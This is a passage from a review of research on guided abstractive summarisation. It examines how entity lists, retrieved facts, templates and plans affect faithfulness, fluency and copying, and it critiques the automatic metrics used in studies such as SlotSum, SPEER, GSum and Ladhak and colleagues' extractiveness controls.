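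*Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that looks up facts for medical papers. The program takes pairs of entities from a paper, such as iron and anaemia, and searches three medical reference systems (UMLS, ICD-10 and SNOMED-CT) for entries that mention both. It passes the three entries closest in meaning to the paper to the summariser, along with the paper and a list of its entities. One entry for iron and anaemia is "Iron deficiency anemia in mother complicating childbirth". This names a condition rather than a finding, and it may be unrelated to the patients in the paper.

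They trained five models in this way and tested them on the papers alone. Training with the list of entities raised entity precision by between 2 and 14 points for four of the five, and adding the retrieved facts raised it by another 0.3 to 1.6 points for those four. The fifth model, T5, got worse at both steps. Entity precision is an odd test of this method, because any entity that comes from the reference systems and not from the paper lowers the score. The study used only automatic scores, so it does not show whether the retrieved facts made the summaries more accurate or more useful.

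### Leaving gaps for the facts

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition*, separate the facts from the wording. Their system, SlotSum, writes short descriptions of artists and footballers from web pages about them. It starts with a template:

> [full name] (born [birth date]) is a professional footballer who plays for [current club].

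A second model fills each gap, or slot, from the web pages. If a slot's label matches an entry in a trusted list of facts, the system then replaces the model's answer with that entry. Slots with no match can keep the model's answer or stay blank.

For the human test, annotators answered three questions about each of 20 people, using only the summary. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one nothing, and a question that the summary left open 0.1:

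| | FactCC | Human test (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.416 | 1.46 |
| SlotSum, no trusted facts | 0.207 | 1.46 |
| SlotSum, corrected, other slots keep the model's answer | 0.559 | 2.08 |
| SlotSum, corrected, other slots blank | 0.585 | 2.05 |

Without trusted facts, the template did not help in the human test and halved the FactCC score. A slot labelled "birth date" prompts the model to write a date even if the web pages don't contain one. Similarly, BART's FactCC score fell from 0.416 to 0.304 when Zhu and colleagues gave it a list of labels without the facts.

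The trusted facts account for the improvement. They came from structured data about the same people whose Wikipedia introductions served as reference summaries, so they were close to an answer key. When BART received them as ordinary text, it scored 0.842, well above SlotSum's results in the table. The template makes errors easier to find and correct, but only inside the slots. For example, SlotSum described the Spanish footballer Marc Muniesa as Portuguese. The correction step fixed his name and date of birth but not his nationality, because it was part of the template's wording.

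### Laws that cite other laws

Legal summaries often need outside facts. An EU regulation of March 2019 sets rules for the prospectus that a company publishes when it sells shares or other securities. Its official summary lists a 2020 regulation that amended it. A lawyer needs to know about the amendment, but the 2019 text could not have mentioned it.

In *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025) studied legal experts' summaries of documents from a collection of 1,504 EU legal acts and a private collection of French legal documents for local authorities. They counted laws, organisations, places and people as entities. They report that 66% of the entities in the EU summaries and 68% of those in the French ones were absent from the source document, although their printed counts for the EU come to 62%. Other documents in the same collection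 mentioned about 40% of the missing EU entities and 66% of the French ones.

To find missing entities, the researchers built a graph that links each document to its entities, its subject and similar documents. A program then collected entities that were up to three links from the document but did not appear in it. Most of its suggestions were wrong. For EU laws, it found 36% of the outside laws that the experts had cited, but the experts had cited only 21% of the laws it suggested. The program added 20 of its suggestions, chosen at random but balanced by type, to the start of the document, and a fine-tuned model called LED wrote the summary.

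The main measure was a "non-factual hallucination rate":

non-factual rate = entities in the generated summary but not in the expert's / all entities in the generated summary

| | EU acts | French documents |
|---|---|---|
| LED without suggestions | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| LED trained on the experts' outside entities, tested with suggestions | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| LED trained and tested with suggestions | 0.68 | 0.81 |
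| Entity Coverage Control | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| CTRLsum | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| LED trained and tested with the experts' outside entities | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The model did better when its training lists were as unreliable as the ones it received after training. A model trained only on correct lists did worse on EU acts than a model with no list. The gain over Entity Coverage Control, which uses no outside entities, was just 0.02 on the EU acts and 0.01 on the French documents.

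The name "non-factual" is misleading because the measure counts any entity that the expert left out, even if the document contains it. With suggestions, 34% of the entities in the EU summaries were in the document, but only 20% were in both the document and the expert's summary. So 14 percentage points of the 68% "non-factual" entities were in the document, compared with 7 points of the 73% for the model without suggestions. Subtracting these entities leaves those found in neither text, which fell from 66% to 54%, a larger improvement than the paper reports. Some of that 54% may also be correct. The same subtraction is less reliable for the French documents because the published figures do not quite add up.

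The suggestions were also meant to add correct outside entities. On EU acts, the share of the experts' outside entities that the model included rose from 19% to 30%, counting only those that occur elsewhere in the collection. On French documents, this share barely changed, from 9% to 10%, and such entities fell from 4% to 1% of all entities the model named. The lower non-factual rate on French documents therefore did not come from adding more correct outside entities.

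There was no human evaluation, and the printed examples suggest that one would have found serious errors. In a summary of the EU's 2017 regulation on gas supply, the guided model once gave the regulation's number as 2017/1939 instead of 2017/1938. It also added Regulation 347/2013, which the expert had cited but which was not in the document. This addition would count as a success in an entity count, even though it appeared in a garbled sentence about "the date of expunishment of the Treaty".

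### Checking a claim against the model's memory

The main reply is that a reader can check a claim against the source, but not against the model's memory. The article doesn't name the mayor, so a reader who doubts "Mayor Ruth Adeyemi has said" will find no more support there for Adeyemi than for Peter Harris. The reader must search elsewhere, as the annotators did for the BART summaries. A fact from a database is easier to defend if the summary shows where it came from, because anyone can then check the record, such as the Wikidata one that links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire.

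Stored knowledge can also override the source. Song, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing names in news articles in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*. One article was about a Canadian woman arrested in Turkey for insulting the president. They replaced "Turkey" with "Portballintrae" throughout, but an ordinary BART summariser still wrote that she had insulted "the president of Turkey".

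They measured how much such a change lowered the probability a summariser gave to the correct name. On XSum articles chosen to provoke this kind of conflict, the average drop for PEGASUS was 0.73. Filtering the training data reduced it to 0.68, and CLIFF, a training method designed to improve faithfulness, left it at 0.73. Song and colleagues then added training pairs in which they had made the same change to both the article and its reference summary, so that the model had to follow the article. This reduced the drop to 0.13 but slightly lowered ROUGE. The test articles were made in much the same way as the new training pairs, which probably helped.

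In the altered article, though, "Turkey" was an understandable answer, because the text still mentioned the town of Kars and President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Inferring Turkey from Kars is like inferring Cambridgeshire from Wimblington, which Dong and colleagues wanted their system to do. Training a model not to infer Turkey may also discourage it from inferring Cambridgeshire, and the study did not test for that.

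Song and colleagues did not test large language models, but these also mix the two kinds of knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, asked GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions about short passages and told it to rely only on the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's own knowledge than when the two agreed. When told instead to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% with a plausible one that contradicted it. The tests used questions rather than summaries, but the results suggest that telling a model to use only the source, or to add only what it knows, will not always work.

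*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that models summarised most books better from the full text than from memory alone.

There is some evidence that people are better than models at adding outside facts. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they checked claims against outside knowledge instead of the source alone, the human summaries scored higher, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 depending on the measure. They argue that people usually add outside material to give context, while models more often fabricate it, so checking against the source alone is unfair to people. But in their tests, the source-only check put the human summaries below the models' average on only one of five datasets, a collection of science news.

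The models' instructions also differed between datasets. The prompt for science news invited them to explain technical terms, while the prompt for the other four datasets, which included summaries of EU law, forbade any information that was not in the source. A model that followed this second instruction would have to leave out the 2020 amendment to the prospectus rules, which the EU's own summary includes.

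## Does the summary stay fluent, informative and in its own words?

Guidance usually has little effect on how closely a summary matches the reference, but it often improves the choice of content. Few studies measured fluency separately. Even fewer checked whether guided summaries were more faithful only because they copied more of the source, which is the easiest way for a summariser to avoid errors.

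A guided summary can get worse in four ways, and each needs its own measure:

| Possible cost | Example from the warehouse story | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Less fluent | "Marlow Bay warehouse two guards had failed in March inspection." | People's ratings of grammar and coherence |
| Less informative | "There was a fire in Marlow Bay." | People's ratings of informativeness, or the share of the reference's entities that the summary includes |
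| Further from the reference | An accurate summary in different words from the journalist's | ROUGE |
| Less reworded | The article's first sentence, copied whole | The share of words or phrases that are not in the source |

Researchers often use ROUGE to measure fluency and informativeness as well. Zhang and colleagues, who put a code for entity precision before each source, used ROUGE "to evaluate the fluency and salience" of their summaries. But a summary containing the reference's words in random order would get a perfect ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on word order, but they give lower scores to fluent paraphrases as well as garbled sentences. Sharma and colleagues found that SENECA, their entity-driven system, sometimes left stray words at the end of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, which raised ROUGE scores but made the summaries less coherent.

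Measures of rewording have a different weakness, which is that they count invented words as rewording. The invented name "Peter Harris" adds two words that the article lacks, so it makes a summary look more abstractive.

### Costs in the guided systems

This table shows what several guidance studies reported, with the figure without guidance first and the figure with guidance second:

| | ROUGE-1 | Human rating | Average length in tokens | New phrases |
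|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROST, XSum | 47.6 → 47.8 | Quality out of 5: 4.09 → 4.11 on easier items, 2.93 → 2.81 on harder ones | 22.3 → 21.1 | – |
| FROST, CNN/DailyMail | 44.1 → 45.1 | – | 68.7 → 65.8 | – |
| JAENS, CNN/DailyMail | 43.4 → 42.4 | – | – | – |
| Entity precision code, XSum | 44.8 → 43.8 | Quality out of 3: 2.31 → 2.43 | – | – |
| SENECA, New York Times | 47.0 → 47.9 | Grammar out of 5: 4.47 → 4.11 | – | – |
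| *GSum* with keywords, CNN/DailyMail | 41.6 → 42.2 | – | – | More |
| *GSum* with relation triples, CNN/DailyMail | 41.6 → 41.4 | – | – | More |
| *SPEER* with Zephyr, recent hospital admissions | 48.1 → 48.3 | – | 168 → 188 | – |

Both JAENS figures come from models trained on filtered data. The grammar rating of 4.47 is for See and colleagues' unguided system, because the raters did not see SENECA without its entities.

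ROUGE-1 changed by about a point at most, except for larger losses when a method removed unsupported names that the references still contained. On FROST's harder XSum items, the combination of filtered data, planning and deletion had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the eight systems that people rated (42.9, compared with 48.9 for the baseline) but the highest human rating for quality. The control code's effect on ROUGE-1 also depended on the references. It lowered the score by a point on XSum, but not at all on medical papers or a collection of chat dialogues, although entity precision rose by about two points on both.

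Fluency is hard to judge from the human quality ratings because they combine it with other qualities. Narayan and colleagues defined a great summary as relevant, accurate, concise and fluent, and took off a point for each quality it lacked. A summary that lost an invented name could therefore gain a point for accuracy and lose one for fluency, leaving its rating unchanged. The ratings of the control code cover 50 articles and give only an overall score of low, medium or high. They also show that a more faithful system can be rated lower for quality. A version of the system trained on Wikipedia text instead of XSum was faithful more often than any other system in the comparison (31% of summaries), but it had the lowest quality rating, 1.73 out of 3.

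SENECA is the only system in the table with a separate grammar rating. Three raters read its summaries of 30 articles and scored them lower for grammar than the unguided system's. However, Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference between the unguided system and a second version of SENECA, which scored almost the same as the first. They suspect that SENECA made mistakes when it merged sentences. The second or third sentence of its summaries often had no subject. The second version, trained with an additional reward for coherence, tended to avoid this. Its ROUGE-1 score was slightly lower, 47.6 against 47.9, but the raters considered it slightly more informative and coherent.

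An automatic measure of coherence gave a much more favourable result. On New York Times articles, SENECA scored 0.73 with entities and 0.06 without them. The scoring model had learned to give neighbouring sentences a higher score when they mention the same entity, so it was likely to favour a system built around entities. On CNN/DailyMail, a version of SENECA trained to raise this score reached 0.63, while the human-written summaries scored 0.55.

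Forcing a summariser to include specific words can harm fluency. When Mao and colleagues required the word "britannia", the model put it after the end of a sentence. The model has to put a required word somewhere, even if there is no natural place for it. Plans and keyword lists let the model drop an awkward entry, which probably makes such errors less common.

The evidence about content is better. The raters gave SENECA 4.26 out of 5 for informativeness and the unguided system 3.63. FROST's summaries matched more of the reference's entities while using slightly fewer words, so the extra unsupported entities in its XSum summaries did not come from writing longer ones. When Nan and colleagues filtered their training data, their models included a slightly smaller share of the reference's names on all three datasets. On XSum, for example, the share fell from 80.1% to 79.4%.

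### Stock sentences in hospital summaries

*SPEER* shows that a fall in ROUGE can be hard to interpret. Marking the important entities in the notes raised Zephyr's ROUGE-1 score from 48.1 to 50.5 on recent hospital admissions. When the model also listed entities before each sentence, ROUGE-1 fell to 48.3 and ROUGE-2 fell from 34.7 to 31.9, below the unguided model's 32.8.

Adams and colleagues call this a necessary side effect of planning. Clinicians' summaries often contain stock sentences with no medical entities, for example that the patient understood the instructions and will see their own doctor in two weeks. These sentences are true of many patients, so a model that adds one will often match the reference, even when the notes don't mention it. Planning seemed to make them less common. On this account, unsupported text had inflated the earlier score, and losing that text was an improvement.

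The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is an impression from reading the summaries, and some other results fit it poorly. If the model had stopped writing unsupported sentences, its ClinDistill score for faithfulness should have risen, but it hardly changed. The average length of the summaries also fell only from 191 to 188 tokens, so other text must have replaced whatever disappeared. A simple test would be to delete the sentences without entities from both the references and the machine summaries and recalculate ROUGE, which should close most of the gap if the explanation is right.

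Even if it is right, some of the lost sentences may have been useful. When the notes do mention an appointment in two weeks, the patient's own doctor will want to know about it, but *SPEER*'s plans contain only problems, treatments and tests.

### Could copying explain the gains?

A sentence copied from the source is almost always faithful to it, so any method that makes a model copy more will tend to improve faithfulness, even if the model is no better at writing in its own words. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) argue in *Faithful or Extractive?* that researchers must account for this effect when they judge a method.

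Entity precision has the same problem, since it can score a model far higher before it learns to summarise than after. Zhang and colleagues tested a BART model on XSum before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model mostly copied from the articles, and 92.6% of the entities in its output were in the source, compared with 54.1% afterwards.

Ladhak and colleagues built a control to show how much faithfulness copying alone can provide. One of their datasets was Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They avoided CNN/DailyMail because its references copy too much, and XSum because its references contain too many hallucinations. They sorted the training pairs by the share of the reference's words that also occur in the source, and divided them into four groups. They then fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group, without any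 technique to improve faithfulness.

The four models learned to copy to different degrees. The other dataset, Wikihow, pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries. For a paragraph about outsourcing, the most abstractive model wrote "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers." The most extractive model wrote "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work", using only words from the source.

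For each model, three crowdworkers judged whether its summaries of 200 articles were faithful. The faithfulness score is the percentage of judgements that said yes. Ladhak and colleagues also tested an ordinary BART model trained on all the data and several systems designed to be more faithful. These are the Gigaword results:

| | Summary words found in the source (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
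| Control, most abstractive | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| Control, second group | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| Control, third group | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| Control, most extractive | 86.94 | 89.17 |
| Ordinary BART | 76.12 | 83.33 |
| Training guided by DAE | 78.23 | 86.33 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 |

The four controls form a curve, and a system has to be above it to show an improvement beyond copying. DAE is a program that checks whether the source supports the grammatical links between words in a summary. The system in the table learned only from the reference words that DAE considered factual. It scored three points higher than ordinary BART, which looks like a success. But its level of copying, 78.23%, lies between the third and fourth controls, so the expected score from copying is:

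86.67 + (78.23 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) ≈ 87.5

The DAE system's 86.33 is about 1.2 points below the curve. A BART model trained on suitably extractive references would have done at least as well, so the DAE system shows no gain beyond copying. Loss truncation, which drops training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, is also below the curve, by 0.6 points.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Ordinary BART is 3.8 points below the curve, so the controls had some advantage besides copying, perhaps because each learned from references of a similar kind. The DAE system copied only 2.1 points more than ordinary BART, which corresponds to about 0.4 points of faithfulness on this part of the curve. It gained three points, so copying explains little of its improvement, although it still failed to beat the control. With only 200 articles, chance could also account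 for the 1.2 points by which it fell below the curve. On Wikihow, the DAE system scored slightly above the curve.

Summaries can also stay faithful with less copying. The selector in the table takes one summary from each of the four controls and picks the most abstractive one that a classifier labels faithful. Its summaries copied much less than ordinary BART's and were slightly more faithful, scoring about 2.5 points above the curve. When Ladhak and colleagues replaced the classifier with human judgements, faithfulness reached 98% with even less copying. For almost every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary.

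None of these systems was guided by entities, relations or events, and there seems to be no published test of a guided system against such a curve. This gap matters because some guided methods resemble the control itself, so some of their gains may be no more than a move along the curve. Nan and colleagues' filter removes reference sentences that contain names missing from the source, which probably makes the remaining references more extractive. Zhang and colleagues' codes group the training pairs by a similar measure. SpanCopy adds a mechanism for copying names.

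*GSum* provides the best evidence against the explanation that guided summaries are more faithful because they copy more. Dou and colleagues counted the phrases in each summary that did not occur in the source, and all their guided models produced more of them than the unguided one. Three crowdworkers also rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles for faithfulness, from 1 to 3. The average rose from 2.12 without guidance to 2.35 with keywords, 2.30 with relation triples and 2.39 with highlighted sentences, all statistically significant gains. More copying would have produced fewer new phrases, so it is unlikely to have caused these gains.

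Whether the extracted facts caused the improvement is less clear. Dou and colleagues also tried guiding the model with summaries of similar articles, and the rating rose to 2.31, about the same as with triples from the article itself, even though those summaries contain no facts about the article. The guided models had an additional encoder and a different structure, which may have helped regardless of what the guidance contained.

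Guidance from other articles could also do harm. For an article about Nathan Dailo, a Sydney father who could get his baby to sleep in 42 seconds, the guidance included a summary about a mother of two who had won a photography award. The model wrote that a "mother-of-two from sydney" had won the award.

Copying doesn't guarantee good grammar either. When the guidance for the same story included a clumsy sentence from the article, the model reproduced part of it as a complete sentence: "by running tissue paper over his son seth makes him sleep."

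### Copying in large language models

Research on language models that answer questions from documents has found a similar tension between copying and readability. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions using mostly direct quotations, then rewrite each answer in several ways. One version paraphrased everything, one could also leave out details and draw conclusions, and one could add information. People rated the answers as more fluent and useful the further they moved from the sources' wording.

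Some of the gain in usefulness came from leaving things out. For example, one question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer joined four quotations about the films and their directors. The condensed version began with "No" and gave each director's nationality.

Readers of the answers took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, even though the paraphrase was supposed to contain the same information. As the answers became more abstractive, citations also fully supported a smaller share of the sentences. The most abstractive answers added information by design, so this drop does not show that rewording alone causes errors. Across all the rewritten versions, between 95% and 100% of the citations supported at least one claim in their sentence.

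Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, looked at answers from six language models to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more tended to hallucinate less. Six models are too few to rule out other explanations, since they differ in many ways besides copying. The researchers then used prompts to make models copy more. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model they tested, averaged over three datasets:

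| | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Copied sentences, put in order | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Copied sentences with short links between them | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Draft revised repeatedly to copy more | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Long and colleagues measure fluency with perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower scores are better. It is only a rough guide because a rare but correct name can raise the score. "Mayor Peter Harris" might well score better than "Mayor Ruth Adeyemi", even when Adeyemi is the correct name.

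Putting copied sentences in order gave the highest faithfulness but read less smoothly by this measure. Repeated revision kept most of the gain and had the lowest perplexity of the four. Adding short links was riskier, and that version came last for both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B when a language model compared the answers for two types of hallucination. This may be because a phrase such as "as a result" between two true sentences can make a claim that neither contains.

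The faithfulness scores come from AlignScore and a similar automatic checker, which may score summaries higher simply because they copy more. Ladhak and colleagues found that three earlier measures gave higher scores to more extractive systems. To tell whether guidance improves the writing or only increases copying, researchers would need to compare guided and unguided summaries from the same language model at the same level of copying, and have people check them against the source.
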